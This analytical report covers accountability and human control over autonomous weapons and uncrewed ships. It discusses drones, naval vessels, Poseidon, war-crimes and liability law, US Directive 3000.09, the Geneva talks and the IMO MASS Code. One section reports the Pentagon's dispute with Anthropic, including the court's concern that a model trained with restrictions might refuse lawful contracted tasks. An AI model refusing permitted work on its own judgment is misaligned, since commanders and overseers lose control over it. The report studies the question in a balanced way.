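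In 2025 Ukraine's stated position was that a human must make any decision to strike, but its practice has since moved away from that. In February 2026, *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) still found that human operators kept control of lethal decisions. By the end of July, Mykhailo Fedorov, recently dismissed as Ukraine's defence minister, was describing tests of a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. He said it had attacked fuel depots and military equipment and killed no civilians. An analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment told Business Insider, according to UNIAN, that every system on the battlefield still had a human in the loop "to a considerable degree". The analyst may be right about routine use, since Fedorov was talking about tests.

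People in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse drones' image recognition. If this works, a drone might miss, or it might target something else that nobody had thought to protect.

An expert cited in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* considers full autonomy premature because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone may develop an error and endanger civilians or its own side. Some vessels travel much farther alone, for thousands of kilometres.

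### Uncrewed vessels

The table compares who can step in. For the military vessels, navies publish little about what the software does after it loses contact.

| Vessel | Who can intervene | Link | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian naval drones | A pilot ashore | Mainly satellite | The boat may drift, or follow whatever instructions it has stored |
| Large US Navy surface vessels | Operators ashore or on another ship, and in some trials people on board or nearby | Satellite and radio | Preset behaviour, or a crew or escort takes over |
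| Orca | Operators, at intervals | Satellite or radio near the surface, sound when submerged | The vehicle continues its programmed mission |
| Yara Birkeland | The crew and a shore centre | Coastal communications | The crew sails the ship |

Ukraine's naval drones have seen the most combat. Boats such as the Magura V5 carry explosives, and a pilot steers them by live video. In February 2024 a group of them sank the Russian corvette *Ivanovets*. Kostiuk and colleagues describe how improvised, isolated attacks grew into a coordinated campaign that pushed back a far stronger fleet and secured export routes. The best-known attacks do not show that a boat can choose a target by itself, because the boats were remotely controlled.

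Somebody outside the chain of command can control the communications link to a remotely piloted vessel. In September 2022, Ukrainian boats heading for the Russian fleet at Sevastopol lost their Starlink connection and washed ashore without exploding. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that Starlink had never been active around Crimea and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to switch it on. Kostiuk and colleagues list dependence on one provider, and limits on where its service works, among Ukraine's vulnerabilities. The incident adds to the many hands problem because it involves a person whom few inquiries would think to include. As a loss of control, it was fairly safe, because a boat that drifts when it loses its pilot is less dangerous than one that attacks.

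The US Navy has tried larger vessels on longer voyages. Leidos, which built the Sea Hunter, said in 2019 that the ship had sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back without a crew, except when people from an escort vessel briefly boarded to check the electrical and propulsion systems. In 2020 a converted commercial ship travelled more than 4,700 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast to California, and the Pentagon said it had operated autonomously for over 97% of the passage. The other 3% could amount to 140 nautical miles, and a ship is most likely to need people in harbours and narrow channels. These voyages are good evidence that software can keep a ship on course across open water, but much weaker evidence that a ship could cope with a breakdown when no escort is nearby. The Navy's smaller boats have collided even under test conditions.

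In 2021 the Navy launched an SM-6 missile from the *Ranger*, another of its experimental uncrewed ships. The launch showed that such a ship can carry the weapon, but not that software could be trusted to select a target for it.

The Orca, which Boeing builds for the US Navy, is an uncrewed submarine about 26 metres long. Boeing has advertised a range of 6,500 nautical miles, which would take 90 days at three knots, a plausible speed for saving energy. The Navy received the first one, a test vehicle, in December 2023. Australia has ordered a fleet of similar vehicles, Anduril's Ghost Shark, for surveillance and strike. The range and endurance figures so far come largely from the makers, and neither vehicle has a publicly known combat record.

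The Yara Birkeland carries fertiliser in containers along the Norwegian coast. In 2017 the companies behind it expected it to sail fully autonomously by 2020, but it began commercial service in 2022 with a crew on board. Its route is about as favourable as a ship could have, since it is short, familiar and close to shore. The crew's continued presence suggests a wide gap between a ship that can sail automatically and one that owners and authorities will let sail unsupervised, although part of the delay may have come from regulation rather than the software.

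### Why the sea makes control harder

A surface vessel can communicate by satellite, but waves and spray may block the antenna of a small boat, and an enemy can jam the signal. Seawater is a much greater obstacle because it absorbs ordinary radio signals within a short distance. Very low frequencies reach submarines some tens of metres down, but they carry little information, and a submarine cannot use them to reply because the transmitters are too large to carry. A submerged vehicle therefore has to come up, send up a buoy or use sound.

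Suppose an operator must approve each attack by an underwater vehicle 30 kilometres away. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second, so the vehicle's request takes 20 seconds to arrive, and the answer takes just as long to return. If the operator decides in 10 seconds, the exchange lasts 50 seconds, during which a ship moving at 20 knots covers about 500 metres. A radio signal would cross the same 30 kilometres through air in a ten-thousandth of a second.

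Limited bandwidth may matter more than the delay. If the acoustic link carries 1,000 bits a second, a good rate at that range, a compressed picture of 100 kilobytes takes more than 13 minutes to send. The vehicle would probably send a short label such as "warship" instead. Like the participants in the drone simulation, the operator would have no way to check the label, so a human in the loop of an underwater weapon may add less control than the phrase implies.

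Remote operators also lose cues that a crew notices without trying, such as a change in the engine's vibration, the smell of smoke or the sound of another ship's horn. An operator ashore has only sensor data. The crew of the *Manawanui* had all of these cues and still misread what their ship was doing, but people on board can at least go and look for themselves.

On a mission of several weeks, salt and marine growth may degrade a vessel's sensors, and its orders can go out of date. For example, many civilian ships may enter a patrol area that had none when the mission began, or the war may end.

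### A vessel that nobody can recall

A country close to war with another might send an armed underwater vehicle to wait outside the other's submarine base, with permission to attack any submarine that leaves. If the two governments agreed to step back a week later, the navy would order the vehicle home, but the vehicle might be deep under water and not due to check for messages until the next day. If it sank a submarine that night, the other government would have lost a crew hours after making the agreement, and would not know whether the order had arrived too late or the first country had broken its promise.

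Uncrewed boats have lost contact with their operators during wars, and drones have completed attacks after their pilots lost contact. Naval mines have sunk ships after the wars they were laid in ended. A mine is easier to manage than an autonomous vessel, though, because it usually stays where it was laid and a navy can tell its former enemy where that is.

Nobody has publicly documented an uncrewed vessel attacking after its navy tried to recall it. Any prediction that a government would retaliate for such an attack, and that the retaliation would grow into a larger war, is conjecture.

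The closest precedent is a crewed submarine, the Soviet B-59. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, it was carrying a nuclear torpedo and had no contact with Moscow when American warships dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. According to later accounts from Soviet veterans, the captain thought that war might have begun and spoke of using the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped to calm him. The accounts differ on how close the captain came to using it. The episode can support automation, because a machine would not have been exhausted or angry, or count against it, because a machine would not have considered whether the explosions were meant as a signal.

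Recent incidents with uncrewed craft give some reason for optimism, because governments seem to find it easier to let an incident go when nobody has died. China seized an American underwater drone in December 2016 and returned it within a week. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the expected deaths would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But in both cases a government acted against a machine, so the incidents reveal much less about what a government would do if a machine killed a submarine's crew.

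### Nuclear-armed torpedoes

Russia's Poseidon is a very large nuclear-powered torpedo that a submarine would release to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. President Putin announced it in 2018, and in October 2025 he said that Russia had tested it with its reactor running. Outsiders can confirm little about how well it worked. The torpedo's speed and explosive yield are also uncertain, and predictions that it would flood coastal cities with a radioactive wave are based on estimates.

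Poseidon may need little autonomy in choosing targets, because a port does not move. The control problem is mainly the length of the journey. At 100 kilometres an hour, a torpedo would take 100 hours to travel 10,000 kilometres. An intercontinental missile, which people cannot recall either, takes about half an hour. During the torpedo's four-day journey, a government could fall, learn that it had acted on a false alarm, or agree to a ceasefire.

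Being unable to recall Poseidon would matter less if Russia used it as intended, to retaliate after a nuclear attack, when there would be little left to call off. It would still be dangerous if the launch were a mistake. The danger would be smaller if Poseidon could reliably receive an order to stop, but there is no public information on whether it can. A state might leave out a communication link for this because it fears that an enemy could learn to imitate the order and disarm the weapon.

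## Who answers for autonomous weapons under law and military policy

After an unlawful attack, the law can hold the attacker, the commander, the state or the weapon's manufacturer to account. Lawmakers and judges developed these routes for weapons that people aimed, and each requires something that may be missing when a machine chooses the target. Armed forces also have internal rules on who must approve a weapon before it is used. Those rules matter more for autonomous weapons because people make most of the decisions about them early.

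### War crimes

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. For most crimes under the Statute, prosecutors must show that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events.

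Someone who programs a drone to hunt civilians meets that test, however autonomous the drone is, but nobody involved with the patrol boat does. The commander knew that a few fishermen ignored the closure, so he knew of a risk, but he did not know that the boat would kill anyone.

Some courts have accepted less. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces besieged Sarajevo, and held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. A prosecutor could argue that the patrol boat's commander was reckless because he accepted a danger he knew about. The argument would be much stronger if he had read the annex on wooden hulls. A rule that depends on what an officer knew therefore gives officers a reason not to ask about dangers, unless the court treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

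Under military law, an American officer can also be convicted of dereliction of duty for negligence, but the conviction would be for doing the job badly, not for killing two people. The victims' families might find that as inadequate an answer as the small faults in the 1987 ferry case.

### Command responsibility

Commanders can be guilty of crimes that they neither ordered nor committed. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible if three things are true:

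- Forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction, and the commander's failure to control them properly contributed to it.
- The commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing the crime or about to.
- The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or report it to the authorities.

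The doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a crime requires a person with a guilty mind. The patrol boat has no mind in the relevant sense. The operator was under the commander's control but committed no crime, since he tried to recall the boat. The designer and the supplier were not the commander's subordinates. The commander is therefore not liable under this doctrine, even if he carelessly never asked what his software was bad at. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent, but that standard applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime.

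Command responsibility makes sense because a commander can train, warn and punish soldiers who are themselves able to obey the law. Courts could apply the doctrine to autonomous weapons by treating the machine as a subordinate and its attack as the crime. But sending a defective autonomous boat to sea is closer to laying a badly planned minefield, which is the commander's own act.

Just Security gives a harder example. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover, and the swarm searches the area for them one by one. If it then attacks something unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target is responsible, because he assessed a group of tanks in one place and the swarm later selected its targets by their resemblance to those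 tanks.

The law becomes clearer after the first mistake. If the patrol boat's commander reads a report on the dead fishermen and sends the boat out again with the same lost-link rule, he can no longer claim he did not know what it might do. Even then, prosecutors would probably charge him for his own decision rather than for a subordinate's crime.

### State responsibility

A state is responsible when its armed forces breach international law, and it owes full reparation for the damage. A claimant usually does not have to identify an official who was at fault. The many hands problem is much smaller here because the acts of the tester, the procurement official, the legal reviewer and the commander all count as acts of the same state.

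The claimant still has to prove a breach. Killing civilians by mistake is not always unlawful, and the state can argue that its forces took every feasible precaution. The missing annex would help the families answer that argument. The navy was entitled to see it and could have learned about the weakness from it, so the navy would find it hard to claim that it did everything feasible to check its targets.

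Getting the claim heard is the greater obstacle. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states accept its jurisdiction, and individuals generally cannot sue a foreign state for what its forces did in a war. After the crew of the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran took the United States to that court. The two governments settled in 1996, before the court had decided who was at fault. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

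### Suing the manufacturer

A family could also sue the company that made the weapon. In the United States, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) makes this difficult. A Marine pilot survived a helicopter crash at sea but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The Supreme Court held that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

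Under the last condition, the patrol boat's supplier might lose this defence if the boat were American, because it knew about the problem with wooden hulls and left the warning out of its summary. It could reply that it had delivered the annex among the contract documents, and the court would have to decide whether that counts as a warning. The rule gives suppliers a reason to disclose defects. Once they do, responsibility passes to the government, much as Sparrow thought it should pass to an informed buyer.

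The fishermen's families would face a second obstacle in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). Relatives of passengers on the Iranian airliner had sued the United States and companies that helped build the *Vincennes*'s air defence system, and a federal appeals court dismissed the case. It held that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people at whom the military directs force, even if the military has misidentified them. The ruling also protected the companies. So a contractor may not be answerable to a fisherman's widow for bad targeting software, even though it may be answerable to a Marine's father for a bad hatch.

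### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, assigns duties before anything goes wrong. Its central rule is that a weapon's design must leave the people who command and operate it room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where and how the weapon is used.

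Leaving the required level of human judgement unspecified is sensible as engineering, since a gun that shoots down missiles needs less supervision than a drone over a city. But it makes blame harder to decide, because an inquiry after an attack cannot easily find that an officer exercised too little judgement if nobody had said how much was enough.

Every weapon needs testing and a legal review. For weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves, the directive adds a senior review, which the 2023 text divides into two stages.

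| Stage | Who must approve | What they have to be satisfied of |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows appropriate human judgement and limits the chance and the consequences of unintended attacks; there are plans for testing; lawyers have made a first review |
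| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the Vice Chairman | Tests have shown that the weapon is reliable under realistic conditions; controls, training and doctrine are adequate; the legal review is complete |

An American version of the patrol boat would have needed this senior review, because the boat chose its own targets once the link failed. The Patriot, which caused the best-documented deaths from automated targeting, probably would not have needed it, because the directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks. The exemption applies only if the weapons fire at materiel, such as incoming missiles, and not at people.

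The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking Defense noted in February 2023. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic observed in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that the review appeared never to have been used. According to Breaking Defense, this could be because no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to need it, or because any such weapon had received a waiver. The first explanation would mean that the Pentagon was cautious, while the second would mean that its main safeguard had never operated.

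A third possibility is that the review discouraged people from proposing such weapons. Lawfare reported that the review's scope and purpose were unclear, and that some leaders in the department took it for a bureaucratic barrier to building autonomous systems at all. The Arms Control Association thought the 2023 revision was meant to make development easier by clarifying the process. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the revision showed the department was serious about having a process, but considered it an inadequate answer to ethical, legal and accountability concerns.

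### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The directive dates from 2012. A 2017 change only updated the titles of offices, and the Pentagon's announcement of the 2023 revision, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the directive's core as unchanged. The 2023 text remained Pentagon policy through 2025.

In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The stated aims include adopting AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text by the start of December.

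The memorandum also holds commanders accountable for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties. Neither that passage nor the targeting doctrine that the military revised in April settles who answers for an attack on the wrong target abroad. A Bloomberg report published by NDTV quotes the doctrine's warning that reliance on AI "requires the establishment of unambiguous ethical guidelines", but the doctrine does not supply them.

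In July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created the post of manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems, who reports directly to the department's leadership, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). In the autumn he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and in December *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on a memo with deadlines for setting it up. A single command could bring knowledge and authority together, but it could also add another office between the supplier and the officer who launches the weapon.

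### Whether more signatures improve control

The senior review now involves more officials. The 2012 text required the same three officials to approve a weapon for development and again for fielding. One of them was the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the department had since split that job between two under secretaries. Under the 2023 text, one of these under secretaries approves development and the other approves fielding. The one who approved development may therefore never see the test results.

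Extra reviewers help if they can catch different mistakes. If three reviewers work independently and each has an even chance of noticing a defect, all three will miss it only one time in eight. If all three rely on a supplier's summary that leaves the defect out, they will miss it every time. The third reviewer then doesn't improve the chance of finding the defect, but does add another person who can say that the file looked complete.

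Adding another signature does not necessarily reduce anyone's responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's measure. But people may check less carefully when they expect others to check. Hawley found something similar among specialists who passed the Patriot's problems on to others as training issues.

A September 2026 Pentagon memo on counter-drone weapons is meant to reduce the number of checks. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, every approval hurdle must have a named owner and a deadline. Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk.

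Naming an owner for each approval is a good remedy for the many hands problem, because investigators would know whom to question. But the memo holds these owners accountable mainly for delay. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, while the published summaries mention no such requirement for approvals. This incentive is the opposite of the one facing Chomanski's drug reviewers, who had more to fear from approving than from waiting.

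Reusing reviews saves time, but it also repeats any error in the first one. If a navy had cleared the patrol boat in waters without fishermen, it would need someone who had read the annex to recognise that moving the boat to a harbour with wooden boats was a "material change". The memo applies to defences against drones, not to autonomous weapons in general. According to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a department release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the memo does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise safety.

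Anyone asked to sign an approval needs to see the known errors and have the power to refuse. They should also have to explain approvals as well as refusals. The directive gives its senior reviewers the power to refuse, but whether they see the errors depends on what their subordinates report.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members adopted eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states must operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. States should also review the legality of new weapons, assess their risks, and guard against terrorists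 acquiring them.

The principles are not binding and do not assign duties to particular people. A navy could accept all eleven, and a supplier's technical annex could still fail to reach the commander. However, a government that endorsed them cannot consistently blame the machine.

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ran from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that a group of government experts had agreed beforehand on elements for a possible instrument, but had not decided its legal nature. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. Khaama Press, relaying Reuters, reported that around 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention's 128 members decide by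 consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

The members agreed instead to spend two years developing an instrument, and the experts will recommend its legal status. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said afterwards that states would decide at the end whether the text should be binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*. Anews reported that he and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN committee vote the month before.

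Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, and diplomats said this had led the conference to cancel some formal sessions, according to the Greek news site InfoCom (2026). Nakamitsu complained that the procedural disputes had prevented members from doing any review of how states apply the convention.

#### The case for a treaty and the case against

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, calls on states to negotiate a new protocol within a year that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The groups argue that the weapons risk unlawful killings and biased targeting, that they erode accountability, and that armed forces will soon depend on them. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and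 to restrict the others.

The United States and Russia had set out their objections in earlier rounds. In a paper for the 2018 talks, the United States argued that autonomy could spare civilians, for example by making weapons more precise or letting them deactivate themselves. It preferred to apply existing law and share good practice. Russia argued in 2019 that existing law was sufficient and that each state should decide what form human control takes.

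Existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever carries them out. But when nobody intended or foresaw a particular attack, there is often no individual the law can punish. A ban could help by making the deployment of certain weapons itself a crime. A prosecutor would then only have to show that the officer knew what he was deploying, which is much easier than showing that he knew whom it would kill.

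The benefit depends on which weapons states ban and which they only restrict. The patrol boat targeted craft, not people, and followed its rules exactly, so it might fall outside both of the Red Cross's bans and be subject only to the restrictions. Barring such weapons from waters with civilian traffic would have protected the fishermen only if the restriction also required someone to check for traffic.

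A treaty also binds only the states that join it. Supporters could negotiate one outside the convention, as governments did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A country's position on a treaty can also differ from what its wartime practice suggests. Ukraine has been testing fully autonomous attacks, yet the Ukrainian site LB.ua (2026) lists it among the countries that supported or could accept a protocol.

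### AI companies as another party

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, an American AI company, fought in court over who may decide how the military uses Anthropic's Claude models, which the Pentagon had used since March 2025. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 on having the models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

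The dispute became public in February 2026. The table gives the main steps since then.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 March | Hegseth notified Anthropic that it was a "supply chain risk" under two separate laws |
| March | Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the Pentagon from applying the label |
| 27 August | Lin struck down the designation under one of the laws |
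| 25 September | A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government urged the full court to refuse |

Anthropic says today's models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. The Pentagon holds that a private company should not dictate how the military conducts operations. Both concerns are reasonable. A company that knows its product's weaknesses should be able to refuse a use it considers dangerous, but voters cannot remove its managers as they can a government.

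Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. In her earlier order, quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, she wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude". The appeals court's majority did not dispute her conclusions but applied a different law. As Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, the law in her case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law the majority applied covers manipulation by "any person". The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public views on AI safety.

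The majority's reasoning concerns the control problem. The judges noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and held that the department "reasonably feared" the company might design the model not to perform tasks the contract allowed. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant. A commander whose software refuses a lawful order has lost some control over it. Software that can refuse orders could also prevent an unlawful attack, as a human gunner might by refusing to fire, but the commander may not know beforehand which orders it will refuse.

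The case was still open in late November. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported the government's argument that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear it. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for the department.

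A supplier's responsibility depends on how much it controls, so the dispute affects who would answer for a death, although neither court had to decide that question. A company that can forbid a use shares responsibility for the uses it permits. If the government insists on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose, it takes over the decision about which uses to allow and should bear most of the responsibility for it. The company still answers for how it built and tested the model and for what it disclosed.

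Anthropic's public objection also serves as a warning. An officer who put one of its current models in charge of lethal attacks could hardly claim he hadn't been told it might be unreliable. NSPM-11 directs the Pentagon to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A company can warn customers about its product's weaknesses without restricting how they use it, but after what happened to Anthropic, other suppliers may disclose less for fear of losing their contracts. Commanders would then know less about the systems they deploy.

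## Who answers for a ship without a crew

Merchant shipping has an older and simpler answer to who is responsible than armed forces do, because every ship has a master. The master, or captain, commands everyone on board and decides whether the ship is safe to sail. *Accountability in an autonomous era* (Andrews, 2024) quotes Ross Macfarlane, who works on autonomous shipping, as saying that crew members who did their jobs badly may share responsibility, but "it always comes back to the master".

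This arrangement limits the many hands problem. Hundreds of people may have built, inspected and loaded a ship, but one person on board, the master, can see the weather, question the crew, and slow down or turn back. SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, forbids the owner to block any decision the master judges necessary to protect life. Even when a local pilot gives the steering orders, the master usually remains in command.

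The shipowner and its insurers, not the master, usually pay for the damage, but the master may lose a licence or face prosecution.

When a ship has no crew, its master may work in an office in another country, rely on sensors someone else chose, and leave most decisions to software. In *MASS*, Elsayed, a ship's captain, treats the uncertainty about the master's role and location as a safety concern and argues for adequate crewing as a precaution. Adequate crewing would preserve the old arrangement but remove much of the reason for building such ships.

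### Duties written for people on board

Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires each country, as the flag state, to exercise effective control over the ships on its register. It must ensure that each ship is in the charge of a qualified master and officers, and that the crew is suitable in number and skill for that type of ship. The article does not say that these people must be on board. Leite Neves da Luz argues in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the article is concerned with qualified and effective control, whether or not it comes from the bridge. Cheema and Sarandinaki (2024) note in *The Warship's Remote Operator* that scholars still disagree about whether a team ashore can be "in the charge of" a ship.

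Article 94 can reasonably be read as allowing a remote master, but only if the master can actually run the ship. If the master has little influence over the ship, the flag state may satisfy the article's wording without exercising effective control.

The collision regulations of 1972 are harder to adapt. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out "by sight and hearing" and by all other available means. Cameras and microphones might count, although the rule's drafters had human eyes and ears in mind. Under Rule 2, following the other rules does not excuse neglect of any precaution that ordinary good seamanship requires, and a ship may break them to avoid immediate danger. A sailor who sees a yacht wandering across a channel may guess that its skipper is a beginner and keep well clear. A programmer can make software keep a wide distance from all yachts, but cannot list every sign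 that a sailor would notice.

Under Article 98, flag states must require masters to help anyone in danger of being lost at sea, as far as they can without serious danger to their own ship, crew or passengers. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that this duty may be especially strict for uncrewed craft, because a rescue would put no crew at risk, but that craft without rescue equipment may have no such duty. That exception would give builders a reason to leave the equipment out.

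The IMO has closed most of this loophole for cargo ships. According to MarineLink's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025), the IMO's safety committee decided in June 2025 that uncrewed ships should be able to assist people in distress. The MASS Code requires each ship to have its own rescue plan. Survivors must be able to use any rescue equipment on board without a crew's help and stay safely on the ship until they reach land. The Code excludes warships, so navies can still build vessels with no means of rescuing people.

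### A master who need not be on board

In 2023, a joint working group of three IMO committees had already agreed on the MASS Code's principle that every ship, at any degree of autonomy, should have a human master who can intervene. This master might not need to be on board, according to IMO's *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS-JWG) 2nd session*.

The MASS Code turns this position into more detailed provisions:

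- **Location:** the master may work at a remote operations centre, but should be on the ship if anyone else is.
- **Succession:** several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at a time. Each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over.
- **Place of control:** only one place can control the ship at a time, and displays on the ship and at the centre must show which. This should help to prevent mode confusion like that on the *Manawanui*.
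- **Override:** the means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of that system.
- **Records:** the ship should store enough data to reconstruct what people and software decided, and keep it for at least 30 days.

Read literally, the Code's provisions on the master's location require the master to be on board as soon as an uncrewed ship picks up a survivor, but its rescue chapter assumes that survivors will talk to the operations centre. Flag states will presumably follow the rescue chapter, since a master ashore cannot board a ship in mid-ocean.

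Ships and centres also need certificates, and a centre should have a separate one for each ship it operates. The flag state, or an organisation acting for it, should inspect both the ship and the centre.

The voluntary Code took effect on 1 July 2026 for cargo ships. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out a timetable for replacing it with binding rules:

| Date | Planned step |
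|---|---|
| December 2026 | The safety committee starts on a framework for learning from ships that use the voluntary Code |
| 2028 | Work begins on a mandatory Code |
| By 1 July 2030 | The IMO adopts it |
| 1 January 2032 | It enters into force |

These dates may slip. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations found the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for the last step. The working group that finished the Code also ran out of time to discuss the framework for learning from experience.

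According to the same report, the committee saw no need, for now, for separate provisions on delegating the master's duties. On a crewed ship, the master sleeps while an officer keeps watch and calls for help when needed. The Code permits a remote centre to change masters with every shift instead. But a two-week voyage with eight-hour shifts would then have 42 periods of command, and at each change the new master might miss something the last one knew.

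### Several ships and a weak link

The 2023 working group also agreed that one master could be responsible for several ships "under certain conditions", and left the committees to decide what those were. The IMO's Code sets no maximum number of ships. A centre with several ships needs a separate crewing document for each and a watchkeeping plan approved by every flag state concerned. If the centre adds a second ship after authorities have approved the first, the authorities may need to review that approval.

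Suppose that each ship needs the master's full attention for six minutes in every hour, at unpredictable times. If a master has five ships and one of them needs attention, the chance that at least one of the other four needs it at the same moment is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

With ten ships, the chance is about 61%. This assumes that the ships get into difficulty independently, which is optimistic. A fog bank, a satellite failure or a faulty software update can affect them all at once, and the master then has the least time for each.

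The Code partly addresses this. Operators should be able to pass one ship's alerts to another workstation, and an abnormal situation that affects more than one ship counts as an alarm. In an emergency, dedicated operators should be able to take control. Operators can do much of the work, but the master remains responsible for every ship, including those he is not watching.

A weak communications link leaves a remote master even less time to act. Two ships six nautical miles apart, approaching head-on at 15 knots each, meet in 12 minutes. If the link is down for the first five minutes and the master needs four more to understand the situation, he has three minutes left to turn a loaded ship.

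If the link stays down, the ship should enter its fallback state, perhaps by stopping or heading for open water. The Code calls for responses that can be tested beforehand and for a connection that survives any single failure. These precautions are sensible, but a ship that stops in a busy lane is itself a hazard, and the master cannot redirect it without the link. Other vessels may not have to keep clear of it, either. The collision regulations give that privilege to a vessel that exceptional circumstances have left unable to manoeuvre, and it would be hard to argue that a ship whose software can still steer qualifies, especially if its link often fails. At the session that adopted the Code, some delegates said that the IMO had not yet dealt adequately with connectivity and called for an analysis of whether networks had enough capacity.

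The master therefore loses the ability to intervene in one of the situations where he is most likely to need it, and is left with only the control he had beforehand. Under the Code, he approves the voyage plan, and the company's procedures should preserve his "overriding authority". He can use this authority to keep a ship with an unreliable link in port, or to refuse a sixth ship when five are already too many, but it is much weaker if the company replaces masters who refuse.

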